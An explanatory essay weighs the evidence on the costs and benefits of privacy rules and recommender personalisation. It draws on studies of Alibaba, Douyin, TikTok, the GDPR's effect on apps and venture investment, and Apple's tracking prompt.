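Search accounted for 87% of spending by these two routes even when the home page was personalised, so the collapse in home-page spending reduced the total by only about 5%. Judging by the published margins of error, the true change in spending could be anywhere from an 11% fall to a 1% rise, but the 9% fall in orders is statistically clear. Neither total includes purchases by other routes, such as a seller's own page.

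When the home page stopped showing people the category they had clicked on most in the previous month, they viewed 10% more search results in that category, and their queries became slightly longer and more specific. They did not search more in categories they had shown little interest in. People who knew what they wanted therefore searched for it, which took some effort. Search views of furniture and groceries also rose, by 26%, with vaguer queries, presumably because the home page had prompted people to look for them.

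### How far the Alibaba result reaches

Random assignment makes this strong evidence about the first day of an abrupt ban, but it is much weaker evidence about a lasting ban because Alibaba removed the data without redesigning anything. A company that expected to work without personal histories would probably make the search bar more prominent, ask customers which departments they like, and use contextual data such as the product on the screen. It might also use recent activity, as Meta does when it chooses less personalised advertisements based on the last two hours. The experiment compared only full data with none, so it can't show how much of the loss two hours of clicks would recover.

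The long-run loss could be larger than the one-day loss. Someone who finds the home page useless for a month may go to a rival. The experiment also gave sellers no time to respond and included only a small fraction of their customers. If a law applied to everyone, the scissors shop might advertise more or move to a specialist site, either of which would cost it money.

Three of the paper's five authors worked at Alibaba, and the 2020 version lists four there. Alibaba depends on personalised selling, so it has an interest in showing that data rules are expensive and might not have published a result that showed otherwise. But the customers were assigned at random and the journal has made data files available, so the 81% is probably about right for what it measures, though it is a bad estimate of what a privacy law would cost a shop.

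### What clicks and purchases leave out

Even a perfect estimate of lost sales would not measure harm to customers. Suppose the home page shows Ana a £30 lamp that she values at £32. If she buys it, she is £2 better off. Without the recommendation, she searches and finds a £24 lamp that she values at £30, which leaves her £6 better off, less the value of her search time. Sales are £6 lower without the recommendation, but Ana may well be better off.

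The customer can also lose more than the shop. If Ben would pay £100 for a rare sewing machine part but misses an offer to buy it for £10, he loses £90 in value and the shop loses a £10 sale. Personalisation is most valuable to customers in cases like this, where they would not have found the item themselves, and sales figures understate that value.

Customers' time is also left out. Customers in the treatment group looked at 39 fewer products on the home page and 8.5 more in search, so they viewed about 13% fewer products in all. This could mean that they missed browsing they would have enjoyed, or that they saved time.

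The same problem is worse for free services, where the company usually measures success by time spent. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a short-video platform that tried to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it promoted videos in which celebrities told viewers to rest. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they wanted, and that it adjusted when the campaign revealed this.

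The recommender had improved by the usual measure. It matched videos to tastes more closely, and people watched more. But the platform had started the campaign because it thought people were watching too much at 3 a.m., and a longer session at that hour is hard to count as a benefit without knowing how the viewer felt about it the next day.

Economists can measure benefit more closely by asking what people would choose for themselves in advance. The Hamilton Project, an economic policy programme in Washington, describes an experiment in which people could limit their own future use of social media and were willing to pay to keep the limits afterwards. Using less also modestly improved their reported well-being, and they lost less sleep. *Digital Addiction* (2022), by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who ran the experiment, estimates that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. Cofone's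 participants, by contrast, preferred flexibility to commitment in choices about privacy. Temptation seems to matter more for watching videos than for disclosing data.

### Switching personalisation off on Douyin and TikTok

If people regret some of the time they spend on an app, a less personalised version might serve them better. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* reports a test on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. Researchers paid one group to go without personalisation for four weeks and another to stop using Douyin altogether, and compared both with people who used it as usual.

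People who had gone without personalisation for four weeks used Douyin significantly less afterwards. They also said they worked or studied more efficiently, and they had a lower opinion of the app. Those who had given up Douyin entirely went back to their old level of use, and their mental health was worse. Neither group changed in cognitive ability or in how polarised their opinions were.

This evidence is weaker than that from the Alibaba experiment. The trial registered in *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* (Gao, 2022) had about 75 people in each group. Groups that small can reliably reveal only differences of nearly half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people vary) or more, so a smaller effect on cognitive ability could easily have gone unnoticed. Participants also rated their own efficiency, and people who have just been paid to give something up may like to think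 it did them good.

The treatment would also have removed more than the personalised feed, because participants switched personalisation off by logging out of their accounts. Some of the effect may have come from losing contact with friends on the app, or from the small nuisance of using it as a guest.

Use may have been lower afterwards because the four weeks broke a habit, as supporters of the off switch hope, or because the recommender came back worse after missing four weeks of data. *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, by Gao, Gao and colleagues, describes a larger trial that can help to separate these explanations. Participants are asked whether the recommendations had become less engaging, and to guess the aim of the study. *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)* (Gao, 2025) gives the planned size as 750 people, in three groups of 250. The four-week treatment began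 in December 2024. Participants earned 10 yuan (about $1.40) for each week they stayed logged out, and a program checked eight times a day whether they had logged in.

One experiment avoided the problem with logging out. *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction* (Masciantonio and Gugushvili, 2025) describes a two-week trial with 612 people in the EU, where TikTok has to let users turn personalisation off. Turning it off significantly reduced problematic use but had no measurable effect on mental health or on hostility between political camps. People also felt that the app responded less to their tastes. In a separate American survey of 500 people, those who felt that TikTok responded well to them also tended to feel better, although this is only a correlation.

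The two experiments make it fairly likely that personalisation keeps some people on these apps longer than they would like, but they don't support the larger claim that removing it makes people happier. Personalisation is also only one possible cause. In its preliminary findings against TikTok, the European Commission also named infinite scroll, autoplay and persistent notifications, according to DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026).

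Two planned studies use better measures of benefit. Gong (2025), in *The impact of algorithm and digital addiction on human capital accumulation*, planned a trial with about 900 students that uses university records of their marks and attendance, which don't depend on how efficient the students feel. Gao, Lyu and Meng (2025), in *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin’s Personalized Recommendation Algorithm*, planned to tell some of 1,200 Douyin users that turning personalisation off can reduce overuse or broaden what they see, then check whether they turned it off and left it off. A lasting choice by people who knew the likely effects would be better evidence of benefit than clicks or minutes of use.

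### Apps after the GDPR

Privacy rules can change the data a product uses, but they can also prevent a product from existing, and the people who would have used it never find out what they missed. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tried to measure this loss in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019, a period that includes the start of the GDPR on 25 May 2018.

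The number of available apps reached 2.8 million at the end of 2017 and fell by almost a million within a year. Most people would hardly have noticed, because the apps that disappeared had few users and together held an average market share of about 3.3%. Launches of new apps also fell by 47.2%, which matters more because the apps that nobody launched could have included a major success.

Janßen and colleagues compared groups of apps by launch date to test whether developers could predict which apps would fail. The groups launched after the GDPR had a 45.3% smaller share of use than earlier groups, almost the same as the fall in launches. The number of apps that reached 100,000 installations fell a little less, by 40%. If developers could have predicted the failures, the new costs would have stopped only those apps, and use would have stayed about the same. Developers were apparently poor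 at predicting success, so the missing apps would have been nearly as popular on average as the ones that appeared.

The paper then estimates what the missing apps would have been worth to users. The answer depends on how easily one app can replace another, on a scale where 1 means that apps are interchangeable. The estimate is 0.361. In a simplified version of the model, the share of value that remains after 47.2% of apps have gone is

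$$(1-0.472)^{\,1-0.361} = 0.528^{\,0.639} \approx 0.67$$

Users therefore lose about a third of the value they get from apps, or 32% in the full model. If apps were interchangeable, the exponent would be zero and users would lose nothing.

### Whether the GDPR was the cause

In a response published by the University of Oxford (2022), the privacy researchers Kollnig and Binns argue that the study mostly measured Google clearing out its app store. Old apps had piled up in the Play Store for ten years. In December 2017 Google announced minimum technical standards and then began removing apps that did not meet them. It was also getting better at catching copies of popular apps.

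The dates support them. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in late March 2018, about two months before the GDPR took effect, and another half a million by the end of April. Nearly half of the fall between March and October had happened by then. Janßen and colleagues used quarterly data, which puts April and June in the same period. Apple's App Store, which had always removed outdated apps, had no similar drop. Europe brought in less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, so a European law seems an unlikely reason to withdraw a third of the world's apps.

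Janßen and colleagues point out that apps asking for sensitive permissions, such as access to contacts or location, were about twice as likely as other apps to disappear within a quarter (29.7% against 15.6%). The GDPR could explain this, but so could Google's removal of apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. Of the apps made in the EU, 42.1% disappeared within a year, compared with 37.7% to 50% in six countries outside it. Janßen and colleagues take this to mean that the GDPR affected developers everywhere, but one would also expect it if the GDPR had little to do with the disappearances.

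The Oxford critique is less damaging to the finding about new apps, which matters more for the estimate of lost value. Launches also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's clear-out can't explain. But launches began falling on both stores well before May 2018, and both companies were tightening their rules. Apple, for example, had started rejecting apps made from commercial templates.

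Some of the best evidence is from an October 2019 survey of 650 German app developers. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had left the business, so the true shares may be higher. The GDPR evidently stopped some apps, though these answers don't suggest that it stopped half of them. If it caused half of the fall in launches, the formula above gives a loss of about 16%.

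### Venture investment

Investors have to guess which products will be worth building, so their decisions are an early sign of what a law discourages. In a 2018 working paper, *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman compared young technology firms in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR took effect in May 2018. Relative to the American firms, European firms made 17.6% fewer deals a week, and the average deal was 39.6% smaller.

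This design is better than a simple before-and-after comparison, because anything that affected both places equally cancels out. It can't remove the effect of something that happened only in America, such as a few unusually good months for its start-ups. The data also covered only the first months of the law. Investors often wait when they don't know how a regulator will behave, so some of the missing deals may only have been delayed. Venture investment reached a record in both Europe and America in 2021, so Europe's record doesn't show that the GDPR's effect had worn off.

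Research on what firms earned has a different difficulty, which is that the law restricts the kind of software websites use to count visitors. Yuan and colleagues cite a study by Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver in which recorded page views and revenue from EU users fell by about 10% after the GDPR. But when a visitor refuses consent, a sale can go unrecorded even though the shop still receives the money. Janßen and colleagues also mention studies in which the customers who did consent became more valuable to advertisers, which made up for those who could no longer be tracked.

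### Small advertisers and app developers after Apple's prompt

Apple's tracking prompt restricted a narrower set of data than the GDPR did, but small businesses had a lot to lose from it. A national supermarket can advertise to everyone, but a firm that sells climbing shoes wastes most of its advertising money unless it can find climbers.

Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues measured the value of such data in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* (2022), an experiment with more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. For some users, Meta targeted advertisements without any information from other apps and websites. Without that information, the median cost of winning one extra customer would rise 37%, from $43.88 to $60.19. Small advertisers seemed to suffer most. Some of the researchers worked at Meta, which was publicly fighting Apple's prompt at the time.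 As at Alibaba, the experiment removed the data all at once, so nobody had time to adapt.

Aridor, Che and colleagues studied the effects of the actual prompt in *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (2024). After it arrived, the share of people who clicked on Meta advertisements aimed at likely buyers fell by about 37%, compared with advertisements that relied less on tracking. Online shops that had depended heavily on Meta lost revenue relative to others, and the smaller ones were affected most. These results broadly agree with the experiment's, so the cost to small advertisers is hard to dismiss as a lobbying claim.

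App developers seem to have coped better. *The Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework on the App Ecosystem* (Cheyre, Leyden et al., 2023) found no sign that the prompt drove developers off the iPhone. *The Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency on App Monetization* (Kesler, 2023) found that iPhone apps became somewhat more likely to charge users, especially through in-app purchases. Part of the cost therefore moved from advertisers to users. Someone with a good income may prefer to pay a few pounds to avoid being tracked, but someone who can't spare the money loses an app that used to be free.

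### Whether privacy rules favour large firms

Before the GDPR took effect, critics warned that it would protect the biggest technology companies from competition. Reason's *Study*, an article in a libertarian magazine, repeats this view. This can happen in two ways. First, compliance has a fixed cost. If lawyers and paperwork cost €50,000 a year, that is a tenth of the revenue of a firm that earns €500,000, but a negligible share of Meta's. Second, most rules are stricter about sharing data than about using data a company has collected itself, an issue that also arose in the disputes over Apple's prompt and Google's cookies.

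Websites use tools from other companies for jobs such as counting visitors and placing advertisements. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites and found that, in the week after the GDPR took effect, they used 15% fewer of these suppliers for EU visitors, and market concentration rose by 17%. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern on more than 110,000 websites. All suppliers lost business, but Google lost relatively less.

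A firm can therefore become more dominant even as it shrinks. If the number of websites using Google's tools falls from 50 to 48 while the number using a small rival's falls from 20 to 15, Google's share of the combined total rises from 71% to 76%. In this example, privacy improves because there is less tracking overall, but competition gets worse.

By the end of 2018, the number of suppliers and the overall concentration had returned to about their earlier levels, although the effect persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. This is awkward for both sides, because the damage to competition and the reduction in tracking were both mostly temporary.

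Size alone does not protect a company from the effects of Apple's tracking prompt. Meta, one of the largest holders of personal data in the world, said in February 2022 that it expected the prompt to cost it about $10 billion that year. It had data on what people did on Facebook, but it depended on other companies' apps for data on whether they bought the products advertised there. Firms like Amazon and Alibaba are best placed because people see the advertisement and make the purchase in the same place.

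Lawmakers can also choose rules that apply to the largest firms, as the EU did with its Digital Markets Act and its requirement to offer recommendations not based on profiling. The claim that privacy rules favour large firms is fairly convincing for the GDPR's early effects and for bans on sharing data, but it doesn't apply to privacy rules in general.

### What privacy is worth

These studies all measure the costs of privacy more carefully than the benefits. Alibaba's experiment counts lost sales but puts no value on any benefit to customers whose histories the recommender stopped using. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own study and say policymakers have to weigh their estimate against other aims. They also find that new apps became less intrusive. About 50% asked for at least one sensitive permission before the GDPR and close to 44% afterwards, though part of that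 decline had begun earlier. Among all apps, weighted by use, the share fell from 75% to 71%.

Permissions reflect only a small part of the benefit. They leave out a breach that exposed less because a company had deleted old records, an employer who never learned about an illness, and a person who felt free to look something up. Some of these benefits go to people who made no choice, such as Ben, whose messages are on Ana's phone. Many are events that didn't happen, which are as hard to count as apps that nobody built.

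In *How Much Is Privacy Worth Around the World and Across Platforms?*, Prince and Wallsten (2022) had people in six countries choose between imaginary services that differed in price and in what data they shared. On average, people wanted $8.44 a month to share their bank balance and $6.05 to let a company read their texts, but only $1.82 to share their location. This suggests an assistant that reads people's messages needs to be considerably more useful to them than one that uses their location.

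The survey prices reflect only the harms people can imagine. People also ask for far more money to give up privacy than they would pay to get it. An analyst who assumes the company owns the data would therefore put a much lower value on a privacy law than one who assumes the user owns it, even with the same people and data.

The alternative is to look for harms that fell, as Bian, Pagel and colleagues did in *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (2023). Apple's prompt protected only people with Apple devices, so they compared American ZIP codes with many and few iPhone users, before and after the prompt. Where the share of iPhone users was 10% higher, complaints about financial fraud fell by about 3%. Complaints are an imperfect measure of fraud, and iPhone owners tend to be richer, which could affect the result if fraudsters changed their targets in 2021 for some other reason. But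 the money that people did not lose to fraud can be compared directly with the extra money that small advertisers had to spend.
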